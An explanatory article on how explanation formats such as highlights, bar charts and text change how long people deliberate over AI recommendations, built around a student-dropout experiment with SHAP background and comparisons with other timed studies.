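# How the format of an explanation affects the time people spend on AI advice

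## What is being shown, and what is being timed?

A decision-support system recommends a choice and leaves the final decision to a person. Some of these systems also explain the recommendation, and several experiments have timed how long people think about the advice with and without an explanation. In a typical trial, a volunteer looks at a university student's record, which covers grades, courses passed, family background, tuition fees and debts, and submits a prediction of whether the student will graduate or drop out. Then the AI's prediction appears, sometimes with an explanation, and she decides again. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, gave each participant fifteen such cases. Their study, the Bremen experiment, compared four ways of showing the AI's prediction: with no explanation, with coloured highlights, with a bar chart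 and with a text.

Deliberation time is the time between the AI's recommendation appearing and the person's final choice. It matters because human oversight of AI assumes that people consider explanations closely enough to catch errors. The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it.

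### Feature importance and SHAP

In machine learning, a "feature" is an input fact, such as a grade or an age. A feature-importance explanation shows how strongly each feature pushed the AI towards or away from its recommendation in a particular case. For example, unpaid fees may strongly affect the recommendation for one student but barely affect it for another.

A common way to get the numbers is SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. It divides a prediction into one contribution per fact, and the contributions add up:

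prediction = base value + sum of the contributions

For a model that uses M facts, the prediction is f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M. The base value φ₀ is the expected prediction without any facts about this student. Each other φ is the amount by which one fact raises or lowers the prediction.

An invented model uses four facts about a student to score their chance of graduating from 0 to 100, and its average score is 60. The model is a weighted sum and the facts are independent of each other, so by Lundberg and Lee's rule, each fact's contribution is its weight times the difference between the student's value and the average value.

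| Fact | This student | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courses passed | 5 | 3 | +10 per course | +20 |
| Fees paid up (yes = 1, no = 0) | 1 | 0.7 | +40 | +12 |
| Rank of this university among the student's choices | 3 | 1.75 | −4 per rank | −5 |
| Age at enrolment | 27 | 23 | −0.75 per year | −3 |

The score is 60 + 20 + 12 − 5 − 3 = 84, and the system recommends "will graduate".

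Most models in use are not simple weighted sums, so how much each fact contributes depends on the order in which the facts are added. Suppose a second model predicts 60 with no information, 70 with only the courses, 65 with only the fees, and 85 with both. If the courses come first, they add 10 points and the fees add 15. If the fees come first, they add 5 and the courses add 20. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so the courses get 15 and the fees get 10, which still brings the total from 60 to 85. With four facts there are 24 orders to average. Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only additive division with a certain set of properties, including that the contributions sum exactly to the prediction and that a missing fact gets zero.

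In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress that every contribution is relative to a chosen reference. In the invented case, the designers could have compared the student only with students who had paid their fees. The contribution of the fees would then be 40 × (1 − 1) = 0, the base value would be 72, and the prediction would stay at 84. One user could see "+12" for the fees and another could see nothing, even though the model and the score were the same. Explanations also differ between methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also warn against reading contributions as causes. The +12 describes how the model uses the fee record and does not show that paying a student's arrears would help that student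 graduate.

### One set of numbers in three formats

Highlighting colours the important facts where they appear. Spillner and colleagues used green for facts that raised the predicted chance of graduation, red for facts that lowered it, and stronger colour for larger contributions. In the student's record, the cell for courses passed would be deep green, the cell for fees lighter green, and the cells for the university's rank and the student's age faint red. The user can see each fact's direction and rough strength but cannot read off exact contributions, such as the 20, or check that they add up to 84.

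A bar chart puts the contributions side by side on a scale:

```
Courses passed: 5 of 5             |████████████████████ +20
Tuition fees: paid up              |████████████ +12
University: third choice   −5 █████|
Age at enrolment: 27         −3 ███|
```

Charts of this type take some learning. SHAP's *waterfall plot*, a close relative of the chart above, starts at the base value, and each row moves the running total up or down. In its documentation, positive contributions are red and negative ones blue, so red means the opposite of what it meant in the Bremen highlights. The default unit for the example classifier there is log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not, so a bar of length 1 does not represent a fixed number of percentage points. Spillner and colleagues used a tutorial to teach participants to read the bar chart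 and kept a fold-out guide beside each person.

The same four contributions could be written as text: "This student is likely to graduate, mainly because they passed all five of their courses and have paid their fees. Listing this university as their third preference and enrolling at 27 lower the chance a little." This version keeps the direction and order of the contributions but omits their sizes.

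In practice, the content varies somewhat between formats. Spillner and colleagues describe their three formats as showing the same information, but they had ChatGPT write the texts from the importance values, and the texts also suggested reasons, which SHAP does not supply. One explained, for example, that a student at a third-choice university might be less motivated. The numbers also came from different sources. SHAP produced the values behind the bar charts and texts, whereas for the highlights the team fixed the AI's suggestions in advance and then worked out how well each fact fitted them.

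### One step or two

The volunteer in the opening case used a two-step workflow, in which she made a first choice alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final choice. In a one-step workflow, the case and the recommendation appear together and the person chooses once. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls the two-step workflow human-first and the one-step workflow AI-first. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call them sequential and concurrent. Of the 22 experiments in their review, 20 used the sequential workflow.

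The two-step workflow is clearly better for timing because it gives separate durations for the periods before and after the advice appears. A one-step trial gives only a single duration, so nobody can tell how much of it went to the student's record and how much to the advice.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) shows the benefit of separately timing the work before and after the AI's advice appears. Nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-ray images of dogs with the help of an AI tool. Eleven used a one-step workflow, with the AI's findings on screen from the start, and eight used a two-step workflow, in which the findings appeared only after they had made an initial diagnosis. The median total times per image were close, at 152 seconds in one step and 139 in two, with wide variation between people. In the two-step workflow, the radiologists often spent little time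 on the image once the findings were visible, and they changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses. There is no corresponding figure for the one-step group because they saw the findings from the start.

The split may change how people treat the advice, because they have already committed to an answer when they see it. In the same study, the two-step group agreed with the AI slightly less often (89% of findings against 91%). The second clock can also include time spent on the original problem, since someone who is still puzzling over the student's grades when the advice appears will continue to do so.

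### What the clock records

Psychologists have used response times to study the mind for more than a century. Lo and Andrews (2015), in *To transform or not to transform*, explain that this practice assumes that mental processes take time and that any measured time combines several stages, such as taking in the display, processing it and selecting a response. A single measurement can also include a lapse of attention unrelated to the task.

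For AI advice, deliberation time contains at least the following:

- noticing that the recommendation has appeared, and what it is
- reading the explanation, if there is one
- comparing the advice with one's own first choice and with the record
- deciding whether to keep or change that choice
- moving the pointer and clicking
- distraction, from a stray thought to a phone call

The log file records only the total time, so a person who studies a bar chart for eight seconds leaves the same entry as one who glances at it and spends the rest of the eight seconds answering a message.

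Subtracting the time people take without an explanation from the time they take with one isolates reading time only if the explanation leaves all the other stages unchanged. An explanation that mentions a fact the person had overlooked may lead her to go back to the record, and the comparison then takes longer too. The difference in time between two formats therefore covers all the stages together.

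Researchers have to decide how to handle long interruptions. Fogliato and colleagues assumed that a radiologist who spent more than 15 minutes on an image had taken a break, and excluded those cases, about 3% of the total. They call the threshold arbitrary and report that it did not affect their findings. The other common approach is to keep the long times but reduce their influence on the results.

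### Why the analysis uses logarithms

Most response times are short, with a long tail of slower ones, because nobody can take less than zero seconds but some people take minutes. In the Bremen experiment, the mean deliberation time was 13.2 seconds, more than twice the median of 5.9 seconds.

In an invented example, five people take 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds, with a mean of 6.2. If the last person goes to answer the door and takes 180 seconds instead, the mean rises to 40.2, which is far from all five times. The geometric mean, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the times and converting the result back into seconds, rises only from 5.7 to 10.1. It still includes the long time but is much less affected by it.

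Researchers then fit a regression to the logged times. In simplified form:

ln(time) = a + b × (1 with highlights, 0 without) + terms for the other measured factors

Adding b on the logarithmic scale multiplies the time in seconds by exp(b). This time multiplier is the factor by which the condition lengthens or shortens deliberation time with the other measured factors held fixed. The University of Virginia Library's *Interpreting Log Transformations in a Linear Model* uses the example of a coefficient of 0.198, for which exp(0.198) is about 1.22, or a 22% increase. A coefficient of 0 means no change, 0.69 means the time doubles, and −0.69 means it halves. The multiplier compares geometric means, as UCLA OARC's *How do I interpret a regression model* explains for the simple case of two groups, so it should not be read as a ratio of ordinary averages. The Bremen model also gives each participant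 and each case a separate starting level, so that one habitually slow person does not count as fifteen independent pieces of evidence.

The number of seconds a multiplier adds depends on the starting time. A doubling adds 4 seconds if the starting time is 4 seconds, and a minute if it is a minute. The choice of scale can also determine whether there is a finding. Lo and Andrews give the example of younger adults who respond in 600 or 700 milliseconds, depending on the condition, and older adults who respond in 780 or 910. The older group shows the larger effect in milliseconds, 130 against 100, but the two effects are identical as ratios. Lo and Andrews therefore warn against routinely taking logarithms, since a significant difference on the logged scale does not guarantee one in raw time. Proportions are a reasonable choice for comparing formats, but anyone who wants to know how much working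 time an explanation takes needs the seconds as well.

### Overtrust and undertrust

The two-step workflow also records whether the volunteer switched, meaning that her final choice differs from her first. Whether a switch is good depends on who was right. Overtrust is following the AI when it is wrong. For example, the volunteer correctly predicts that a student will drop out, but switches after the AI predicts graduation. Undertrust is rejecting the AI when it is right, as when she predicts a dropout and keeps to it even though the AI correctly predicts graduation. Many papers call these over-reliance and under-reliance.

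Studies differ in how they count cases where the volunteer and the AI independently make the same mistake. For example, she predicts graduation, the AI agrees, and the student drops out. Raees and Papangelis find that ten of their 22 studies count this as over-reliance because the final choice matches wrong advice, an approach they call the traditional view. Another ten look only at cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first, because agreement cannot show whether the advice had any influence. Spillner and colleagues use this narrower count, so overtrust in their results means a switch from a correct first choice to a wrong recommendation. Rates of overtrust from the two kinds of count are not comparable, and a one-step study can use only the traditional count because it records no initial answer.

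## How much longer do people take with highlights, bar charts and text?

In the Bremen experiment, people spent 1.9 times as long on the AI's advice when it came with highlights as when it came with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a text. The study gives good evidence that all three formats slow people down and that text takes longer than highlights, but it does not establish that text takes longer than a bar chart.

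### Fifteen students and four screens

Spillner and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in online studies. The timing analysis covers 283 people, each of whom saw only one kind of screen: 72 saw no explanation, 74 saw highlights, 63 saw bar charts and 74 saw texts. The data come from two rounds of the study, which differed in some details.

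The student records are real and come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Predict Students' Dropout and Academic Success* (2021), which has 36 facts about each of 4,424 students at a Portuguese institution. These include details from enrolment, such as marital status, the parents' education and how high the student had ranked the course among their choices, as well as results from the first two semesters. Besides graduation and dropout, the dataset has a third outcome for students who had done neither by the time their course should have ended. The Bremen participants could choose only graduation or dropout.

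The AI was right about eleven of the fifteen students, but participants received no feedback. They therefore could not learn during the session how accurate the AI was, or notice that a certain kind of explanation tended to accompany its four errors. They also could not tell whether studying the charts led to better answers than ignoring them.

The paper's appendix reproduces the four screens. One shows the AI's suggestion without an explanation. The highlighted version has a short note beside the student's record on what the colours mean. The bar chart covers only the most relevant facts. The sample text, about student 2309, has three paragraphs, two on what makes graduation more likely and one on what makes it less likely.

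Spillner and colleagues designed their experiment to test how the workflow, the presence of an explanation and its presentation affect trust in the AI. They turned to the timing data after many participants failed an attention test hidden in the explanations, so they describe the timing analysis as exploratory. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* explains that treating exploratory findings as if researchers had predicted them leads to overconfidence, because such findings are more likely to be false and to fail when someone repeats the study. That risk is greater for the finer comparisons between formats than for the large differences between having an explanation and having none.

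### How the timing model works

The Bremen team fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that combines effects common to everyone with a separate adjustment for each person and each case. In outline:

```
ln(final-decision time) = intercept
                        + effect of the format
                        + effect of the AI agreeing with the first choice
                        + b × ln(first-decision time)
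                        + effects of personal traits
                        + interactions
                        + adjustment for this person
                        + adjustment for this case
                        + residual
```

The final-decision time is the deliberation time. The terms from the intercept to the interactions are the fixed effects. Two of them account for people deciding faster when the AI agrees with them and when their first choice was quick. The personal traits include prior knowledge of AI. An interaction lets one effect depend on another. For instance, a text could slow down people who know AI by a different factor than people who don't.

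The adjustments for person and case are called random intercepts. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a study of how people reason, explains that researchers include one for the test items as well as one for the participants because they usually want to draw conclusions about all items of a certain kind, not just the sample in the experiment. In the Bremen study, the hope is that the multipliers also hold for student records other than these fifteen.

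The sizes of the adjustments are informative. The model puts the variance of logged time at 0.165 between people, 0.007 between cases and 0.494 for the residual. Taking the square root of each and converting back from logarithms gives a spread that is easier to picture:

- A person who is slower than average by one standard deviation takes about 1.5 times as long.
- A case that is slower than average by one standard deviation takes about 1.09 times as long.
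- A single decision that is slower than the model expects by one standard deviation takes about 2.0 times as long.

The student on the screen therefore made little difference to how long people took. But the same person could easily take twice as long over one decision as over another for reasons the model doesn't capture. This unexplained variation is about as large as the whole effect of highlights, so estimating that effect requires many decisions from many people.

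The fixed effects explain 0.474 of the variance in logged time (the marginal R²), and the fixed and random effects together explain 0.610 (the conditional R²). *Extension of Nakagawa & Schielzeth's R2GLMM to random slopes models* defines the marginal R² as the variance explained by the fixed effects divided by the total variance, and the conditional R² as the same fraction with the variance of the random effects added to the numerator. The marginal R² looks high for response-time data, but it includes the effects of agreement, the speed of the first choice, the personal traits and the interactions as well as format.

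Each person saw only one format, so the experiment compares different people. If the text group happened to contain more slow people, part of their slowness would be included in the estimated effect of text, and the random intercepts cannot correct for this.

The same team found something similar in an earlier experiment, *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023). They asked 80 people to guess whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last, and then to review their guesses alongside an AI's predictions. Half the participants also saw explanations. This group took significantly longer on the review page, as the team had expected. But they had also taken significantly longer on the first page, where both groups saw the same thing, so the difference on the review page can't all be attributed to the explanations.

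The Bremen model accounts for this by including how long the first decision took. The groups are also larger, with about 70 people in each instead of 40. Given how much people vary in speed, two randomly assigned groups of 72 would differ in typical speed by more than about 14% only one time in twenty. An unlucky split could therefore shift the multipliers slightly, but it could not produce an increase of 87% or a quadrupling.

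### The multipliers

The model compares each format with no explanation. The last column below applies its multipliers to a starting time of 4.0 seconds, roughly the model's intercept.

| Format | People | Time multiplier | 95% interval | If the decision takes 4.0 s without an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 | 1 | | 4.0 s |
| Highlights | 74 | 1.87 | 1.36–2.57 | 7.5 s |
| Bar chart | 63 | 3.16 | 2.05–4.88 | 12.6 s |
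| Text | 74 | 3.98 | 2.71–5.85 | 15.9 s |

A 95% interval gives the multipliers that are reasonably compatible with the data, if the model's assumptions hold. All three intervals lie well above 1, which would mean no effect. At the low end of the interval for text, people would still take more than two and a half times as long. The analysis is exploratory, so the exact figures call for some caution, but effects this far from 1 are unlikely to come from a lucky choice of what to include in the model.

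The effects are modest in seconds. From a starting time of 4.0 seconds per case, highlights add about 3.5 seconds, a bar chart 8.6 and a text 11.9. Over fifteen cases, a text would add about three minutes per participant. The 4.0 seconds apply only when all the other variables in the model are at their starting values, so the last column of the table shows illustrative times, not measured ones.

The gap between the median deliberation time of 5.9 seconds and the mean of 13.2 also affects how to interpret the multipliers. Motulsky, Head and Clarke (2025), in *Analyzing lognormal data*, explain that when the logarithms of a set of values follow a bell curve, the geometric mean of the values estimates their median. A multiplier of 3.98 therefore means that the typical decision takes about four times as long with a text. A ratio of ordinary means can be quite different, as Motulsky and colleagues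 show with simulated drug measurements from two distributions whose medians differ by a factor of 4. In their small sample, the ordinary means were 294 and 575, a ratio of about 2, and the difference was not statistically significant. The geometric means were 103 and 302, a ratio of 2.9, with a 95% interval from 1.24 to 6.93. The logarithmic analysis came closer to the true ratio and found a statistically significant difference, although its interval was very wide.

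### Which formats differ from each other?

The Bremen model uses treatment contrasts, which compare each group with the same baseline, so it did not test whether the figures 1.9, 3.2 and 4.0 form a ranking. *How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models* (Schad, Vasishth and colleagues, 2018) illustrates these contrasts with a medical trial in which one group receives psychotherapy, another receives drugs and a third waits for treatment. The contrasts compare psychotherapy and drugs separately with waiting, but not with each other. Likewise, the Bremen model compares text and bar charts separately with a condition that had no explanation, and the paper reports no direct comparison of text with bar charts.

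The intervals allow a partial answer. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings of statistics, gives two rules of thumb for 95% intervals from separate groups. The difference is statistically significant if the intervals do not overlap, and not significant if one interval contains the other group's estimate. Other cases need a direct test, because the difference can be significant even when the intervals overlap.

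The interval for highlights ends at 2.57 and the one for text begins at 2.71, so they meet the first rule. Text and bar charts fall under the second, because the interval for text contains 3.16, the estimate for bar charts, and the interval for bar charts contains 3.98, the estimate for text. Highlights and bar charts fit neither rule, because their intervals overlap from 2.05 to 2.57 but neither contains the other's estimate.

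A rough calculation puts numbers on this. On the logarithmic scale, a 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. The standard error for text is therefore (ln 5.85 − ln 2.71) / 3.92, or about 0.20, and the one for bar charts is about 0.22. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be the square root of 0.20² + 0.22², which is about 0.30. The difference itself is ln(3.98 / 3.16), or 0.23, smaller than its own standard error. The same steps for all three pairs give these results:

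| Comparison | Ratio of times | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Text and highlights | 2.1 | 1.3–3.5 |
| Bar chart and highlights | 1.7 | 0.99–2.9 |
| Text and bar chart | 1.3 | 0.7–2.2 |

The three estimates are not independent, because they all use the same baseline of 72 people who got no explanation. If those people happened to be unusually fast, all the multipliers would be too high, but the ratios between the formats would stay the same. The intervals in this table are therefore somewhat too wide.

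This correction probably matters for the comparison between bar charts and highlights. The interval barely includes 1, and a slightly narrower interval would exclude it, so bar charts probably take longer than highlights.

The correction still leaves open whether text or bar charts take longer. Even under the most favourable assumption, that all the error in the estimate for highlights comes from the shared baseline group, the interval for the ratio of text time to bar-chart time would run from about 0.9 to 1.8. Text could therefore take nearly twice as long as a bar chart or be slightly faster. More participants would narrow this interval, especially in the bar-chart group, which was the smallest. The results do support the conclusion that highlights take less time than either.

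### Whose times do the multipliers describe?

In a model with interactions, a multiplier of 3.98 is not quite an average over all participants.

Schad and colleagues explain why with a simulated two-by-two experiment, which can be retold as a test of text explanations among novices and experts. Novices take 10 units of time without a text and 20 with one, while experts take 10 and 40. The text therefore adds 10 units for novices and 30 for experts, an average of 20. In a regression with treatment contrasts and an interaction, however, the coefficient for text is 10, because it describes only the group coded as zero, here the novices. The additional 20 units for experts appear in the interaction term. Both numbers are correct, but someone who reads 10 as the average effect underestimates it by half.

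In the Bremen model, the effect of format can vary with personal traits, so the format multipliers strictly apply only to people at the reference level of those traits. In the paper's separate model of who changes their mind, the reference group for AI knowledge is people with none. If the timing model uses the same coding, 1.87, 3.16 and 3.98 are the multipliers for people with no prior knowledge of AI.

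People without AI experience were a minority of the sample. The paper reports how often people switched to wrong advice, for those with AI experience, those without it and everyone together. These three rates are consistent only if people without experience accounted for very roughly a fifth of the relevant trials. A fifth of each format group would be about fifteen people.

The width of the intervals also fits this reading. Given the published variances, a simple comparison of two groups of 72 people, with fifteen decisions each, would have a standard error of about 0.07 on the logarithmic scale. The published intervals correspond to standard errors between 0.16 and 0.22, which is about what groups of eight to fifteen people would give. This check is rough, because the other interactions also add uncertainty. But it suggests that the average effect over all 283 participants would have a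 much narrower interval than the published ones, and might be precise enough to show whether text is slower than a bar chart. That average could be higher or lower than the published multipliers.

Spillner and colleagues found no personal trait that significantly changed the effect of format on time. This is weak evidence that the multipliers are similar for people who know AI and people who do not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses that a non-significant result does not show that an effect is absent or even small, particularly when few people took part. With about fifteen novices per format, the experiment would miss a real difference about half the time even if a format slowed one group 1.4 times as much as the other.

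## Do other experiments find that explanations slow people down?

Explanations often slow people down, but not always. In two of five other timed experiments, explanations clearly added time, about 2 to 6 seconds per decision. In a third, any increase was probably below 1.5 seconds. In the fourth, time barely increased in one sample and nearly doubled in another. In the fifth, highlights made people faster. None of the five used the two-step workflow. None timed a bar chart against no explanation either, so they can't be used to check the Bremen multiplier of 3.2 for bar charts.

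### Extra seconds for judging praise and smartwatch advice

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people to judge how tutors had praised a student for solving a maths problem. About half the participants were trained tutors and the others came from Prolific. They first learned in a short training module that effective praise is sincere and specific and credits the student's effort rather than talent, so "good job" is not enough.

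Each person judged 20 tutor responses in each of five conditions. In one, they worked without AI. In the other four, they saw an AI label that classified the tutor's praise as effective or not. The label appeared alone, with written reasons, with highlights, or with both. GPT-4 produced the labels and both kinds of explanation. It made the highlights by repeating the tutor's words and marking the parts it classified as good praise. The highlights are therefore a language model's explanation of its own label, not computed weights like those from SHAP.

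The clock ran from one submission to the next, so it covers reading the tutor's words as well as considering the AI's advice. The average times were:

| Condition | Tutors | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.7 s | 7.2 s |
| Label only | 5.9 s | 6.9 s |
| Label and text | 10.3 s | 11.9 s |
| Label and highlights | 11.1 s | 12.6 s |
| Label, text and highlights | 11.9 s | 12.1 s |

Compared with the label alone, text added 4.5 seconds for tutors and 5.0 for Prolific participants, and highlights added 5.2 and 5.7 (p < 0.001 for both explanations). With either explanation, the task took 1.7 to 1.9 times as long. These are ratios of ordinary means, whereas the Bremen ratios use geometric means. Surprisingly, highlights added as much time as text, although they put no additional words on the screen. In the Bremen experiment, people took about twice as long with text as with highlights.

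People took only slightly longer with both explanations than with one. If the two delays had added up, tutors would have needed 15.6 seconds and Prolific participants 17.6, but they took 11.9 and 12.1. These totals are consistent with two possibilities. People who had read the text may have only glanced at the highlights, or the other way round. Alternatively, most of the extra time may have gone into a second look at the tutor's response, which people take only once however many explanations they see.

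The real slowdown may be larger than the one in the table. Some participants disconnected or did something else during the session, so Chen and colleagues removed outliers with the interquartile-range method, which discards values far outside the middle half of the data. The degrees of freedom correspond to 58 people in their timing test and all 95 in their reliance test. If the filter dropped the other 37, it may have removed some slow but careful readers along with people who were not working on the task. The text made participants follow wrong labels more often, and the highlights had no measurable effect on reliance.

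*Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025) also reports a few extra seconds, in a very different setting. Forty-four people watched half-minute videos from head-mounted cameras and were asked to imagine that they were the wearer. When a video ended, a simulated smartwatch beside it on the computer screen recommended a digital action, such as opening a playlist for a run, and the participant accepted or dismissed it. The researchers measured the time from the end of the video to that click. Of the five experiments, this one has the measure most similar to the Bremen team's deliberation time, although participants had not first chosen an action themselves.

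Everyone made ten decisions in each of four conditions. The first gave no explanation. In the second, the AI explained its reasons in free text, and the user could scroll for more. The third reduced the reasons to four short entries with icons, which named the wearer's goal, activity and location and the object in use. The fourth used the same entries but showed them automatically only when the AI had low confidence in its recommendation. Otherwise the user had to press a button to see them.

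People took 4.6 seconds longer with free text than with no explanation, 1.9 seconds longer with the four entries, and 2.7 seconds longer with the entries and the button. Wang and colleagues give these regression coefficients without a unit, but they must be seconds, because on a logarithmic scale a coefficient of 4.6 would mean that free text made people about a hundred times slower. The paper shows the average times only in a bar chart, so it isn't possible to calculate exactly how many times longer people took with each explanation.

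The same people used both the free text and the four entries, so the two can be compared directly. The four entries saved 2.7 seconds, more than half of the time the free text had added. In interviews, 30 participants complained that the free text was too long, but 23 found the icons or the connection between them hard to understand.

The time estimate for the button condition is slightly higher than for entries that were always visible, even though the button hid the explanation for half of the recommendations. The measured time includes deciding whether to open an explanation, and 30 participants disliked the extra effort of using the button.

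### Little or no extra time

The clearest contrary result comes from an older paper, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020). Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, another website for paid online tasks. Half predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, and the other half predicted whether people in a census dataset had high incomes. Within each half, a third worked without AI, a third saw the AI's prediction and a third saw the prediction with an explanation. After ten practice trials, each person made 50 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

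The explanation was an if-then rule from a method called anchor LIME, which looks for a few facts that are enough to fix the AI's prediction, whatever the other facts are. An invented example is "If the defendant has more than three prior offences and is under 25, the AI predicts reoffending." Such a rule gives no weights and leaves out any facts that count against the prediction, so it is not a feature-importance explanation. The result is therefore not direct evidence about highlights or bar charts.

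Response times did not differ significantly between the three conditions (F(2, 294) = 2.13, p = 0.12). That test includes the group without AI, so it does not directly compare predictions with and without a rule. The published figures still allow a rough limit on the size of any slowdown.

The rule could have slowed people by up to about 1.5 seconds, but a slowdown of 4 or 5 seconds, as in the experiments on praise and smartwatches, would be very hard to reconcile with these data. This limit can be worked out from the census cases, which contain more facts than defendants' records and took 1.6 seconds longer (F = 28.52). For a comparison of two equal groups, the square root of F is the difference divided by its standard error, so the standard error is 1.6 / 5.34, or 0.30 seconds. With 150 people in each group, this implies that individual averages had a standard deviation of about 2.6 seconds.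 Given that spread and 100 people per condition, an F of 2.13 means that no two of the three conditions differed by more than about 0.8 seconds in the sample. The margin of error on such a difference is about 0.7 seconds, which brings the upper limit to about 1.5 seconds.

One reason may be that many participants paid little attention to the AI. When Alufaisan and colleagues asked the 100 people who saw rules about their strategy, only 34 mentioned the AI, 41 described a strategy without it, and the rest left comments that the team could not classify. Feedback may also have contributed, because people who find out after every case whether they were right can soon conclude that the rules do not help and stop reading them. The Bremen participants had no such feedback.

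Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested whether a text helps people understand a chart. They took seven visual explanations from published work, such as a SHAP diagram of a patient's mortality risk and a heatmap of a possible defect on a circuit board, and had a language model write a text for each. Every participant saw all seven charts twice, once alone and once with the text, and half of the participants saw the versions with text first. Participants made no decisions about the cases. On each page they rated how well they understood the model being explained and how much they trusted its prediction, and they were timed until they submitted their ratings. Both versions included the chart, so the study compared one explanation with two.

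In the main sample of 128 people, from August 2026, the median page time rose only from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds. The model of the logged times gives a multiplier of 1.05 (95% interval 0.99 to 1.12). In a validation sample of 63 people, from October 2025, the median rose much more, from 21.4 to 41.1 seconds, and each of the seven pages took between 80% and 158% longer with the text.

Truss and colleagues call this a genuine discrepancy and do not explain it. The two samples had identical medians without text, so the validation sample was not slower in general, and the two groups must have treated the texts differently. Both samples were recruited on Prolific and saw the same questionnaire and charts, but the participants, the date and the texts were different. GPT-4o wrote the texts for the validation sample, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote those for the main sample. If GPT-4o's texts were longer or more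 inviting to read, that would account for part of the gap.

The main sample's times are also too short for careful reading. The text for the circuit board has about 200 words, but the median time on that page was 14.8 seconds, slightly less than the 16.0 seconds without any text. To finish 200 words in that time, a person would have to read over 800 words a minute and would have no time left to look at the image or enter a rating. So at least half the participants cannot have read the whole text. The validation sample spent a median of 31.6 seconds on the same page, which leaves more time for reading.

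It is unclear why more people read the texts in one sample than in the other. General carelessness doesn't obviously explain the difference, because 41% of the main sample and 35% of the validation sample failed at least one of three attention checks. One of these checks may have been faulty, because 41 people in the main sample got it wrong even though the question was only whether 2010 came after 1990.

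The largest reduction in time in the main sample was on a page about predicting someone's job from a short biography with the important words marked in colour. The median fell from 60.8 seconds without the text to 43.0 with it. Some people may have read the text instead of the biography. In the validation sample, the time on this page rose from 51.3 seconds to 92.5, possibly because people read both.

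### Highlights that shorten a search

An explanation can also save time by showing people where to look. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) simulated an inspection job in a chocolate factory. Participants saw a photograph of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars and pressed one key if any bar was faulty and another if all were intact. Before each photograph, a message showed the verdict of a simulated AI for 1.5 seconds. In half of the experiment, a red box then marked where the AI had supposedly found a fault. The researchers positioned the boxes by hand to control the errors. Timing started when the photograph appeared, and participants had to answer within 5 seconds.

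In two experiments with 30 people each, people decided faster on average with boxes than without them. In the first, the average decision took 1.9 seconds without boxes and 1.6 with them. The second used only fractures, the faults that people had found hardest to see in the first, and the average fell from 3.4 seconds to 2.2.

The effect in the second experiment depended on whether the box was right:

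| What the AI did | Without box | With box |
|---|---|---|
| Found a real fault and marked it | 3.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Reported a fault in an intact mould (false alarm) | 4.1 s | 3.1 s |
| Reported a real fault but marked the wrong bar (misplaced highlight) | 3.1 s | 2.9 s |

The last difference is not statistically significant, but Müller and colleagues also tracked eye movements and found that a misplaced box changed how people inspected the mould. Participants searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds instead of 2.6. Their total response times were still similar, probably because they spent the time they saved on checking the box, which contained no fault. They looked at the actual fault in 54% of these trials, down from 75%, and their error rate rose from 29% to 54%.

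False alarms shortened the search even more, from 3.9 seconds to 2.1. The shorter search did no measurable harm in these cases because there was no fault to miss.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Task | Format | What was timed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Judge a tutor's praise | Text, highlights or both, added to a label | Whole task, including reading the praise | 4.5 to 6.0 s longer |
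| Wang and colleagues | Accept or dismiss a recommended action | Free text, four entries, or entries behind a button | End of video to click | 4.6, 1.9 and 2.7 s longer |
| Alufaisan and colleagues | Predict reoffending or income | If-then rule | Response to the case, prediction and rule | No significant difference |
| Truss and colleagues, main sample | Rate understanding and trust | Text added to a chart | Whole page, including ratings | 21.4 to 22.7 s, not significant |
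| Truss and colleagues, validation sample | Rate understanding and trust | Text added to a chart | Whole page, including ratings | 21.4 to 41.1 s |
| Müller and colleagues | Find a faulty chocolate bar | Box around the suspected fault | Photograph to key press | 3.4 to 2.2 s |

The experiments disagree partly because they time different parts of the task. When the measured time includes work that is the same in every condition, the ratio between conditions moves towards 1. The tutors who judged praise took 5.9 seconds with the label and 10.3 with the text, a ratio of less than 2. If reading the praise always took 4.4 of those seconds, the remaining time would have risen from 1.5 seconds to 5.9, about four times as long, which is the Bremen multiplier for text.

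The same correction widens the disagreement about highlights. Subtracting 4.4 seconds from the tutors' times with highlights leaves 6.7 seconds, about 4.5 times what remains with the label, whereas the Bremen multiplier for highlights is 1.9. No other value for the shared time would make the results agree for both formats, because Chen and colleagues found highlights at least as slow as text, and subtracting the same amount from both does not change their order.

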